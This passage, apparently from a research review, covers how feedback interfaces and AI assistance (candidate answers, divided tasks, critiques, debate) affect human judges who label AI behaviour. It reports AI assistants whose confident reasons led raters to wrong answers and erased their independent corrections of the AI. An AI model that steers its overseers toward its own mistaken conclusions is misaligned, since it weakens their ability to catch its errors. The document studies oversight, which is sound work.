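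Suppose a labeller judges completed delivery trips by their total cost. A square of road costs 1, and the program assigns equal probability to a square of brick costing 1 or 3.

| Trips to compare | Chance of choosing brick if it costs 1 | Chance if it costs 3 | Program's uncertainty | Labeller's own uncertainty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 brick or 8 road | 98% | 2% | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
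| 1 brick or 2 road | 73% | 27% | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 8 brick or 4 road | 2% | Almost 0% | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The program's predictions are equally uncertain for the first two questions, but the first gives it about five times as much information. The third is easy for the labeller to answer but gives the program almost no information. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) points out that a choice between two clips can convey at most 1 bit. The first question is therefore close to the best possible.

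Easy questions can sometimes reveal small differences. If the program has narrowed the cost of brick to either 1.9 or 2.1, comparing 4 squares of brick with 8 of road gains only 0.03 bits, while comparing 40 with 80 gains 0.87, assuming that people judge long trips as precisely as short ones. But some differences, such as the quality of the landing in two good backflips, appear only in close pairs. Every question about the landing has a low gain, so the program will tend to choose other questions.

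If the program models the labeller with the logistic formula, which does not account for task difficulty, it may also treat a hard chess comparison as an easy one.

### Making the clips more distinct

In *S-EPOA*, Mu and colleagues changed the agent's behaviour as well as the choice of pairs. Before anyone answers a question, the agent practises without a task and learns a set of *skills*, which are different ways of moving that it can repeat on demand. During this practice it earns more when its movements make it obvious which skill it is using. The program then compares clips of different skills and picks the pairs with the highest score,

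$$(1 + D)(1 + U).$$

$D$ is the difference between the program's predicted returns for the two skills, and $U$ is its uncertainty about the labeller's answer. Both range from 0 to 1. A pair of near-identical clips with $D = 0.1$ and $U = 1$ scores 2.2. A pair with $D = 0.8$ and $U = 0.5$ scores 2.7, so the program shows the labeller this pair first, even though the answer is less uncertain.

Mu and colleagues tested this with a simulated labeller who guessed whenever the two clips came from runs with similar returns. The table shows the share of pairs this labeller could judge.

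| Task | Pairs chosen by uncertainty alone | Pairs chosen with skills |
|---|---|---|
| Running "cheetah" | 33% | 48% |
| Two-legged runner | 24% | 46% |
| Four-legged walking | 36% | 38% |
| Four-legged running | 25% | 29% |

The method helped a lot on two tasks and very little on the other two, and most pairs were still too close to judge. People also labelled pairs that the method chose, 20 in each of three runs per task. Their answers matched the true ranking more often than when three other methods chose the pairs.

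That tests accuracy against a known truth, but higher accuracy doesn't show that anyone saw more. Suppose a labeller is right on 98% of obvious pairs and 52.5% of close ones. If the share of obvious pairs rises from a quarter to a half, average accuracy rises from 64% to 75%, even though the labeller sees and judges no better than before.

The trained robots also performed better in most tasks, but only partly because of how the pairs were chosen. Practising skills improved learning even when the program still chose pairs by uncertainty alone. The full method also learned faster from a simulated labeller that never made mistakes and so didn't need easier questions.

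Avoiding hard pairs can leave out comparisons the agent needs. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot learning to walk. If people only ever say that standing is better than lying on the ground, the robot learns to stand still. They also need to make less obvious comparisons, such as crawling forward against lying still. The same problem arises with optimal and near-optimal clips, which are close by definition. A program that avoids close pairs will ask people to compare fewer such clips, even though these may be the only comparisons that still matter once the agent is good.

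### Comparing groups of clips

Kompatscher and colleagues built an interface that shows all of an agent's recent behaviour at once. It arranges clips by how similar the movements are in a ring-shaped chart, with single clips on the inside and larger groups of similar clips further out. The labeller picks two groups, watches the clips, moves any that are in the wrong group and says which group is closer to the desired behaviour. Grey lines mark suggested comparisons, on which several fitted reward functions disagree, and coloured lines mark comparisons already made.

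The program turns each answer into several labels. It draws 8 pairs from groups of 8 and 5 clips, which is enough for every clip to appear at least once. When the researchers used all 40 possible pairs, the agent often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes giving feedback with this interface and 21 minutes with an ordinary pairwise one. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right, with height as the tie-break, and the researchers checked their labels against the task's true reward. People produced 86.7% more labels with groups than with pairs, and their error rate was 10.8%, compared with 12.8% for pairs.

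The 86.7% increase is in the number of labels, not judgements. If the larger group in each comparison held four clips, people made fewer than half as many judgements as they did with pairs. The group interface still produced correct labels faster. For every 100 labels from the pairwise interface, about 87 of them correct, it gave 187, about 167 of them correct. But labels from the same judgement are not independent, so if someone misjudges two groups, most of the resulting labels will be wrong.

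The error rates are weak evidence that the display helped people see better. Kompatscher and colleagues report no significance test for them, and a difference of two percentage points among ten people could easily be due to chance. People also chose about a third of the comparisons themselves, and they may have chosen groups that were easy to tell apart. The trained robots earned an average reward of 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, but the researchers say the sample was too small to claim that this difference was significant.

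Their larger claim, that the interface raises the final return by 69%, comes from simulated users who picked groups by their true average returns, assuming that a person exploring the chart could perceive them. When every method produced the same number of labels, the advantage over ordinary pairs was no longer significant (p = 0.08). Groups chosen by the program instead of the user did significantly worse than pairs. Most of the benefit of groups therefore seems to come from having more labels.

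The chart is also poorly suited to close comparisons. It groups similar clips, and the program pairs clips only from different groups, so a labeller may never compare a robot's best landing with its second-best unless they select the two clips individually.

Groups could be more useful for rare accidents. A single 100-move trip by the risky van from the earlier example includes an accident about 10% of the time, but a set of eight trips includes at least one about 55% of the time. This would require each group to contain trips by only one driver. A chart that sorts clips by how the movements look would probably separate the accident from the driver's other trips.

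Participants rated the group interface as more efficient and useful but harder to use, and one called it "more cognitively demanding". Kompatscher and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 200 clips at a time and for users who are well trained and concentrating.

### Virtual reality and flat screens

The display can also change what people see in a single clip. de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, had 31 people judge a small wheeled robot that drove around obstacles near a standing person. Each participant compared the same 25 pairs of routes three times, in varying order: in virtual reality, in a video from above and in a video from the standing person's viewpoint. Participants had to choose one route from each pair and could not replay either.

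| Displays compared | Same choice on both |
|---|---|
| Virtual reality and view from above | 69.2% |
| Virtual reality and first-person video | 68.6% |
| View from above and first-person video | 67.0% |

In a study by de Heuvel and colleagues, people changed their answer on almost a third of the pairs when the display changed. The team concludes that preferences can shift with the interface and advises researchers to use one display throughout.

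However, nobody judged the same pairs twice on the same display, so the figures don't separate the effect of the display from ordinary inconsistency. Someone who picks their usual favourite in each pair 81% of the time, whatever the display, will make the same choice on two displays about 69% of the time. If virtual reality had a specific effect, choices on the two flat displays should have matched each other more often than either matched choices in virtual reality, but they matched slightly less often.

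The direction of the changes is some evidence of a real effect. When people chose differently, they tended to prefer shorter, straighter routes on the flat screens and routes that kept further from the standing person in virtual reality. Random changes would not follow this pattern. The researchers did not test these differences for significance because they had not controlled how the two routes in each pair differed.

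They also trained a robot on the answers from each display. The robot trained on answers from virtual reality kept an average minimum distance of 1.33 metres from the person, compared with 1.20 metres for the one trained on answers from the view from above. The robot trained on answers from first-person video took longer routes, averaging 5.4 metres compared with 4.9 for the others. It also had the lowest collision rate, but all the rates were between 4.9% and 5.8%.

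Participants felt more confident in virtual reality and found it a more natural way to give preferences. About 81% ranked it first for usefulness, though the three displays did not differ significantly in ease of use. This study could not show whether virtual reality made answers more accurate, because participants chose the route they preferred and there were no correct answers.

The best display probably depends on the question. Standing in a robot's path, even virtually, may tell people more about whether it passes too close than watching a dot move across a map, but the map is surely better for finding the shorter of two routes. de Heuvel and colleagues didn't ask participants to judge distance and comfort separately, so the answers may have changed because participants perceived the same behaviour differently or because they based their choices on different priorities.

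### "Same", "can't tell" and strength of preference

Some interfaces force a choice, as this one did, and others let people decline. The statisticians Rao and Kupper extended the logistic formula to allow ties in 1967. In their version, the labeller needs a clearer difference before choosing:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta - [f(\sigma_1) - f(\sigma_2)]}}.$$

The chance of preferring the second clip has the same form with the gap reversed, and the remaining answers are "same". The labeller answers "same" more often as $\delta$ increases. With $\delta = 1$, the answers are as follows.

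| Gap | Chooses the better clip | Chooses the worse clip | Says "same" | Accuracy when choosing | Accuracy if forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 1% | 4% | 99% | 98% |
| 1 | 50% | 12% | 38% | 81% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 25% | 46% | 54% | 52.5% |

At a gap of 1, the option to say "same" raises the accuracy of the remaining choices from 73% to 81%, although the labeller sees no more than before. It also cuts wrong choices from 27% to 12% of all comparisons, which helps because confident wrong answers did the most damage in the earlier simulations. At a gap of 0.1, the option makes almost no difference. High accuracy among people who could decline to choose means little unless the researchers also report how often people declined.

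"Same" and "can't tell" should be separate buttons. "Same" means the labeller judged the clips about equally good, so the program can bring their scores together, but "can't tell" gives it no reason to do so. If a labeller overlooks a wasted move and has only a "same" button, the program will learn that wasted moves don't matter. With a "can't tell" button, the program could instead respond by showing a longer clip or another camera angle.

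People could also say how much better one clip is. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues proposed a slider for this in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021). On the simple grid, a labeller asked only to choose will usually pick two steps towards the goal over a step and a bump, and also over two steps away. The program can learn that moving away is the worse mistake only from how rarely people get that comparison wrong. A labeller who answers "slightly better" for the first pair and "much better" for the second provides this information directly. But people may use the slider differently from one another or from one day to the next, as with the drifting ratings that Ji and Chen found. The slider also doesn't help labellers who can't see a difference between the clips.

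### Separate questions in the labeller's own words

Some pairs of clips are close overall because each clip is better in a different way. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that serves toast. In one clip, it picks up the toast with its fingers, which is unhygienic. In the other, it uses a spatula but drops the toast. It's hard to say which clip is better overall, but easy to say which is more hygienic.

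Torne and colleagues let people compare whole clips on several axes, such as speed, hygiene or care. A single network learns to score clips on any axis named in words, using the logistic formula for each axis separately. The robot trains on clips labelled with all their scores, so the researchers can later ask for behaviour that scores highly on the axes they choose.

When one clip is better on one axis and worse on another, asking about each axis separately can give people two differences they can see fairly well instead of one they can barely see. Suppose one clip is better by 1 on speed and worse by 0.9 on care, and the two matter equally. The overall gap is 0.1, so a logistic labeller will pick the better clip 52.5% of the time. Asked about each axis, the same labeller will be right 73% of the time about speed and 71% about care.

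The researchers compared this approach with the usual question about overall quality on four tasks with a real robot arm. For a fair comparison, they collected three to six times as many pairs for the usual question, which matched the number of labels on every task except folding shorts, where matching would have taken too long. The last column gives results for a robot that copied demonstrations and its own successful attempts. Each success rate comes from 20 attempts.

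| Task | Separate axes | One overall question | Copying successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Serving toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The cube task is an uneven comparison because it tests whether the researchers can tell the robot which bowl to use, and a robot with one overall score has no setting for that. But without the cube task, the averages are still 73%, 39% and 40%.

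These large improvements in the robot's behaviour don't show that people judged more accurately, because Torne and colleagues did not check the labels against a known truth. The robot's success also depended on how it used the answers. In a simulated task of putting two objects away, the robot succeeded 84% of the time when people answered a question for each axis and 79% when they answered one overall question, a difference within the margin of error. When the program averaged the scores from the separate axes and trained the robot in another way, success fell to 18%.

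Each label also took the labellers a little over half as long, because they watched each pair once and answered several questions about it.

People wrote their own axes only for the toast task, where they came up with 41 labels that the researchers sorted into six topics. In the other three real tasks, the researchers fixed the axes beforehand. The results are therefore better evidence for asking several questions than for letting people word them. (The paper credits labellers' freedom to write their own axes for a shift in attention during the shorts task, from whether each fold happened to wrinkles and alignment. It also lists that task among those with fixed axes.)

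Separate axes also don't settle trade-offs, which are the hardest part of a close comparison. In the example with speed and care, the labeller never says whether the extra speed is worth the lost care, so someone has to decide that later, when choosing the robot's target scores. If a clip has a single wasted move and no compensating advantage, splitting the question won't make the difference any larger, though an axis called "wasted moves" might prompt people to look for one.

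### Asking for reasons

Asking people for one overall choice and their reasons for it collects the same kind of detail with less effort. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a simulated off-road robot. People compared 350 pairs of routes and ticked reasons from a list, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The researchers trained a network to predict both the choices and the reasons, then trained a robot on the network's scores and an ordinary reward for reaching the goal.

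Three people then compared the trained robots' routes without knowing which robot had produced them. The researchers also tried *regularisation*, an adjustment that keeps the fitted rewards small and smooth. The table shows the results with the human answers given the higher of two weights.

| What the network learned from | Routes that reached the goal safely | How often the three raters preferred the robot's routes |
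|---|---|---|
| Choices | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with regularisation | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with regularisation | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped a great deal compared with choices alone, but regularisation helped more and needs no extra input from the labellers. Adding reasons to regularisation did not improve how raters judged the robot. At the lower weight, raters again slightly favoured regularisation alone, while the combination had the highest success rate. The combination also kept the robot furthest from obstacles at both weights, so the reasons may have taught it something about safety.

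All four networks learned from the same choices, so this experiment measures how much reasons add to an answer, but not whether having to give a reason changes the answer. People might look more carefully if they know they must explain their choice, or they might favour the clip whose advantage is easiest to name, which would worsen the bias towards visible features.

### Saying how a clip could be better

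In the interfaces so far, people compare clips but don't judge whether a clip is as good as it could be. Yang and colleagues came closer to asking for that judgement when they showed people one clip of a robot and asked for a suggestion, such as "move farther from the stove".

To relate such sentences to movement, the program first trains on pairs of clips, each with a sentence describing how the second clip differs from the first. It learns to represent clips and sentences as lists of numbers. If $\phi$ represents a clip and $\psi$ a sentence, then $\phi + \psi$ should represent the same clip with the suggested change. The program then treats the suggestion as an ordinary comparison in which the labeller preferred the changed clip to the real one, without having to produce the changed clip.

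It also assumes that people mention what matters most. Someone who asks for more distance from the stove could have asked for more speed instead, so the program infers that the extra distance would have improved the clip more. One sentence can therefore imply many comparisons, but the method relies on the program interpreting the sentence correctly. In tests on two simulated robots, the program matched sentences to the right direction of change 85% and 83% of the time.

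Ten people used both methods with a real robot arm that had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. They answered 20 questions with each method, and after every fifth question they rated the clip that the program ranked highest at that point.

| | Suggestions | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| People who found it time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| People who found it adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
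| People who found it convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Suggestions scored 23.9% higher on average in the survey, and people took 11.3% less time per question even though they had to type. With suggestions, they also rated the chosen clips significantly higher over the whole session. These ratings fell between the fifth and tenth questions, possibly because ten people are too few for a stable average. The researchers also wonder whether people are more lenient when they have watched fewer clips. Such leniency could also affect the comparison between methods, since a person answering 20 questions watches 20 clips with one method and 40 with the other.

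To make a useful suggestion, people have to see how a clip could be better, which is close to what the regret model assumes they can do. Yang and colleagues built this ability into their simulated labellers, which have access to the best possible clip and usually mention a feature on which the current one is worse. The human study didn't test whether real people's suggestions were right. For example, a person could confidently tell a robot to move faster when it is already moving as fast as it safely can.

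Suggestions also worked poorly near the optimum when the program used them one at a time. In simulation, a robot that followed each new suggestion improved quickly but never reached the best clip. Yang and colleagues think it cycled among good clips because it ignored earlier suggestions. "Move faster" doesn't specify how much faster, so a robot that is slightly too slow may become slightly too fast. When the program instead fitted a reward function to all the suggestions together, it found the best clip in its test set, and did so sooner than with comparisons.

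### Which results concern accuracy

The table sorts the studies by whether they checked people's answers against a known truth and by which qualities on Metz and colleagues' list their main results concern.

| Study | People's answers checked? | What the main results measure | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues, *S-EPOA* | Yes | Correct answers, on easier pairs | Precision |
| Kompatscher and colleagues | Yes | Labels per minute, wrong labels, users' opinions | Ease, precision |
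| de Heuvel and colleagues | No | Agreement between displays, confidence | Independence from context, ease |
| Torne and colleagues | No | Robot's success, time per label | Expressiveness, informativeness |
| Nayak and colleagues | No | Robot's success, raters' preference | Informativeness |
| Yang and colleagues | No | Users' ratings, time per question | Expressiveness, ease |

Both studies that checked people's answers changed the pairs along with the interface, so easier questions alone could explain a lower error rate. The training experiment on the delivery grid is better evidence about accuracy because every group judged the same 500 pairs. It found a gain of 7 points. None of the six studies measured bias, which would require pairs in which the better clip looks worse.

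The evidence that interfaces save time is much stronger than the evidence that they help people tell behaviours apart. Groups and separate axes both produce more labels per minute of watching, and more labels can make up for random errors. The robots trained on separate axes also performed far better, which is enough for anyone who mainly wants a good robot, whether or not the labellers' judgement improved.

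Asking people to judge behaviour on separate axes or to suggest improvements looks more promising than virtual reality or a chart of clips for telling optimal from near-optimal behaviour, because these questions direct attention to particular faults. A simple test would show two groups the same pairs of delivery routes, with a single wasted move in some of the routes. One group would say which route in each pair is better, and the other would say how each route could be shorter. If the second group found more of the wasted moves, asking how to shorten the routes would have helped people see them.

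## Whether AI assistance makes human judges more accurate

A labeller who is asked how a route could be shorter still has to find the shortcut. An AI could find it and point to the square where the van wasted a move. The labeller might then see a difference that no camera angle or chart would have shown, or might not see it and simply trust the AI. Labellers who see the difference and labellers who trust the AI give the same answer whenever the AI is right, so researchers can tell them apart only in cases where it is wrong.

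AI can assist human judges in four main ways. It can offer several candidate answers with a reason for each, divide the judgement into smaller questions, or critique the behaviour. Two AIs can also debate each other in front of the judge.

### Different mistakes

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest study of the first two forms, with 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 items. Three people judged each item without help, three with candidate answers, and three after an AI had divided it up. The items came from eight datasets and included questions such as whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task and whether a statement about a culture was true. The researchers looked for datasets with reliable answer keys on which a test model scored below 70%, because people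 can add little where an AI is nearly perfect.

Each group's answer was the most common answer among its three raters. Unaided groups were right on 62.5% of items, and the AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right on 65.3%. The groups and the AI often failed on different items.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Group right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Group wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew whether to believe the group or Sonnet would be right on 78.0% of the items. If another AI, Gemini 3 Flash, replaced Sonnet, they would be right on 76.6%.

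Unaided people were also more useful partners for an AI than another AI was. On the items that Shi and colleagues held back for testing, picking the correct answer whenever Sonnet or Gemini gave it would yield 74.9% accuracy. Pairing either AI with the human groups instead would yield 78% or 79%. The people were slightly less accurate than both AIs, but the two AIs tended to make the same mistakes.

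### What happened to the corrections

For the candidate answers, Sonnet listed up to three possibilities, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled the list and hid Sonnet's confidence so that raters wouldn't simply pick the answer with the highest confidence. For the divided tasks, Gemini broke each item into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the others blank. Raters could edit Gemini's answers and had to supply the missing ones.

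Help seems to have made little difference on average because the averages combine a gain and a loss. Groups with candidate answers were right on 61.7% of items and groups with divided tasks on 64.5%. The table shows how many right answers the groups would give on 1,000 typical items, calculated from the published percentages.

| Form of help | Items | Accuracy, unaided | Accuracy, with help | Right answers, unaided | Right answers, with help |
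|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | Sonnet right | 76% | 84% | 498 | 546 |
| Candidate answers | Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 127 | 71 |
| Divided task | Gemini right | 78% | 89% | 493 | 565 |
| Divided task | Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% | 132 | 80 |

With candidate answers, groups gained 48 right answers where Sonnet was already right and lost 56 where it was wrong. Their total barely changed, but the losses matter more because Sonnet's answers already include the 48, while only the people had been getting the 56 right. A perfect choice between the group's answers and Sonnet's would now reach about 72% accuracy, down from 78%. With divided tasks, groups gained 72 right answers and lost 52, which raised their accuracy by 2 points, but the best possible combination with Gemini fell from about 77% to 71%.

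A rater who copied Sonnet every time would raise their accuracy from 62.5% to 65.3% but never correct Sonnet's mistakes. A company that trained a robot on such answers would be paying people to repeat Sonnet's answers. More raters wouldn't help, because everyone who trusts the same AI makes the same mistakes.

Hiding Sonnet's confidence did not prevent this. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right answer in the deception dataset, and 16% in a dataset of chatbot replies. Sonnet's written reasons were apparently enough to persuade them. In one conversation, a chatbot answered a question about eating disorders in a way that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet's list included that reading,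 but it also included an argument that the chatbot's second message was truthful, and two of the three raters who saw the list agreed with that argument.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random, so the comparisons between conditions are observational. Some groups were also small. On detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, accuracy was 89.7% without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with divided tasks, but all the unaided judgements for that dataset came from just 11 people.

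Accuracy in the assisted groups rose where the AI was right and fell where it was wrong, as it would if raters deferred to the AI. Less careful raters in those groups could explain a general fall in accuracy, but could not easily explain this pattern.

The overall averages depend heavily on a few datasets. Candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on 300 questions that require looking up facts. Sonnet could search the web when it answered these questions alone, but not when it was helping people. Without this dataset, candidate answers would have raised average accuracy by about 1.3 points. Both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on 120 questions about bias and fairness. An AI that knows more than the raters can help them, at least when it is right.

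Most of the tasks also involve judging one item, not choosing between two behaviours. The exception is a set of 800 pairs of chatbot replies, where the correct answer is the reply that the original user preferred. Unaided groups matched the user's choice on only 46.1% of the test pairs, no better than chance, possibly because they couldn't see the earlier conversation.

When the two replies had nearly identical wording and the group disagreed with Sonnet, the group was right 42 times and Sonnet 25 times. When they disagreed on other pairs, Sonnet was right 75 times and the group 28. People may therefore have something to add when the options are close, though a split as uneven as the first would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Replies with nearly the same wording can also differ a lot in quality, so these pairs don't necessarily compare optimal replies with near-optimal ones.

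AI help could also remove this advantage. In one pair, both replies made the same four points about music and hormones, but one ended by asking about a film the user had watched, and the other added a generic introduction and conclusion. The user and all three unaided raters preferred the reply that asked about the film. Both AIs treated the question as out of place, and all six raters who had help chose the other reply. Neither the AIs nor the raters had the earlier conversation, so they couldn't know whether the user had mentioned a film. The raters' reasoning may therefore have been sound, but it was no longer independent of the AI's.

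### Evidence without a verdict

An AI can also show people the evidence it found without giving its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, which people marked as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Its verdict was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several unaided people.

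The AI fact-checker was much less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. It judged 60.5% of them correctly, while people judged 71.3% correctly. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of people different parts of the fact-checker's output. On the 280 difficult sentences, accuracy improved significantly only when people saw the search results and selected quotations without reasoning or a verdict.

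| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | Better (79.3%, against 71.3% unaided) | No clear change (64.0%, against 61.5% unaided) |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

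Showing judges the AI's verdict and reasoning improved their accuracy most when the AI was right and reduced it most when the AI was wrong, so there was no clear improvement overall. Showing them quotations improved accuracy when the AI was right and did not measurably reduce it when the AI was wrong. A quotation can still be useful to a judge when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

When a larger group used the quotations on the difficult sentences and the researchers took majority verdicts, people and AI together reached 91.3% accuracy, significantly better than the AI combined with unaided people.

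The benefit had disappeared by a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice and unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. On the difficult sentences, the quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and the full output with reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were alone. Perhaps practised raters had learned to find the evidence themselves but could still be misled by the full output. A display that helps beginners may need to change as they improve.

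A judge can use a web page to check when a bridge opened, but it is less clear what would count as evidence that one behaviour is better than another. On the delivery grid, the nearest equivalent is a map marked with the remaining distance, which comes close to showing the regret. For a backflip, the AI could show the two landings side by side, but the labeller would still have to know what a good landing looks like.

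### Critiques and debate

In a critique, an AI looks for faults in someone else's work, and in a debate the other side can reply. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to attack, so a judge who couldn't find the fault alone may recognise it once it is pointed out.

The two opposing arguments in the fact-checking study were a simple debate, with one turn per side and no replies. The arguments neither helped nor misled people, and Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored them.

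*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports more encouraging results, but its judges were language models, not people. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A copy of that model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition left out the critic.

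The gains in the table are in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
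| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | Not significant | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | Not significant | 67% | 53% |

(With simpler instructions to the judge, the Qwen3.5-122B gain fell to 7.3 points but remained significant.)

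Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critic to summarise. Elasky and colleagues can't say which condition matters more, because there were only five pairings and each met both conditions or neither.

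Most of the benefit came from the judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. The critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the benefit, and the later exchanges made no measurable difference. For someone who only wants a more accurate label, a single independent critique would therefore take less effort and be about as good as the full exchange.

The condition about checking probably applies to people too. A labeller can check "The van wasted a move at the third square" by tracing the route, but "The first robot shows better balance" is much harder to check. A labeller who can't check a claim must either trust the critic or ignore it. A critic that is better than the labeller at spotting small mistakes will raise accuracy, but the labeller can catch the critic's own mistakes only if its critique can be checked.

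Elasky and colleagues also note that, in earlier experiments, debate helped judges more when they could not see the text under discussion than when they could. A labeller comparing clips is in between, because they can see the clips but not what the agent could have done instead. A critic could describe those alternatives.

### Dividing a judgement

Dividing a hard judgement into smaller ones is an old idea in this field, and it works well on the simple grid. A labeller who would miss a wasted move by eye can still work out a segment's regret by counting its moves and the squares to the goal before and after it.

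But Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that dividing a task helps only if people can judge each part more easily than the whole. They consider whether people could check AI-written research on the safety of future AI systems. A typical part of that task would be judging how relevant an experiment is, and experts might disagree on this as much as on the whole. Chess has the same problem, because the position after a move can be as hard to judge as the move itself.

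Even if assistance splits a verdict into parts that are easier to judge, the verdict may not be more accurate. Suppose it depends on three parts, and a mistake on any of them makes it unreliable. A labeller who judges each part correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets all three right only 73% of the time. A logistic labeller without assistance is just as accurate when the gap in regret is 1.

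Judgements about separate parts of a task may also share an error. Suppose five people each approve one stage of a delivery route, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, all five will be wrong about once in 100,000 routes. If they all rely on the same map, and one map in ten omits a roadblock that affects every stage, all five will be wrong once in ten. Anyone who treated the approvals as independent would be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods for dividing judgements have no satisfactory way to combine such judgements.

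A more basic problem with the tasks Gemini divided was that it usually answered the parts as well. On the questions about culture, it filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank. For one pair of chatbot replies, it asked which showed more empathy, whether the two shared the same template text and which was better overall, and answered all three questions. Every assisted rater accepted its conclusion, though all three unaided raters had chosen the other reply. Gemini had chosen and answered the steps that the raters seemed to be working through.

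Dividing a task into smaller questions can also leave out the original question. Shi and colleagues describe earlier work by Xu and colleagues in which dividing the task helped people with facts and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation, and none addressed whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

### Asking specialists what is wrong

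Another approach divides the work among people, who answer without the AI's help. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) observe in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* that a heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can often say that it isn't the heart. They show how to measure an AI's accuracy from answers of this kind.

Suppose each question has $K$ possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The program picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the right answer is theirs. If the specialist says no, the program records that option as wrong. An AI that answers the question correctly never picks the recorded option, while one that answers incorrectly picks it with probability $1/(K-1)$. If the AI avoids the recorded options a share $q$ of the time, its accuracy is therefore

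$$A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2).$$

With four options, an AI that avoids each wrong option 90% of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

Such answers carry less information than the right answer would. With $K$ options and an accuracy of $A$, the program needs $1 + (K-2)/A$ times as many of them to measure accuracy equally precisely. That is about four times as many in this example, but 71 times with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%. Yin and colleagues had roughly those numbers when they used an AI to sort Japanese financial reports by industry.

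When a labeller compares two behaviours, $K$ is 2 and the method changes nothing, because identifying the worse one also identifies the better one. The method could be more useful with a larger set. One person might rule out clips with a bad landing and another might rule out clips that waste energy, even if neither could pick the best. This would leave only clips in which nobody had noticed a fault, but several near-optimal clips might remain along with the optimal one. The formula also assumes that exactly one option is right.

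No specialists took part in the experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the "wrong" answers from answer keys, so the results confirm the arithmetic but do not show how reliably specialists can rule out answers.

### Keeping the labeller's judgement independent

The surest way to keep people's judgement independent is to collect it before they see the AI's, but someone must then decide which judgement to use when the two disagree. Choosing by confidence worked well in the fact-checking study, but much less well in the larger one. Across 260 ways of choosing between people and AI, Shi and colleagues found that the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two alone, even when they picked the best rule for each case after seeing the test results. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five on 39 items that people had judged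 correctly, so a rule that favours the AI when its answers are consistent will miss those corrections.

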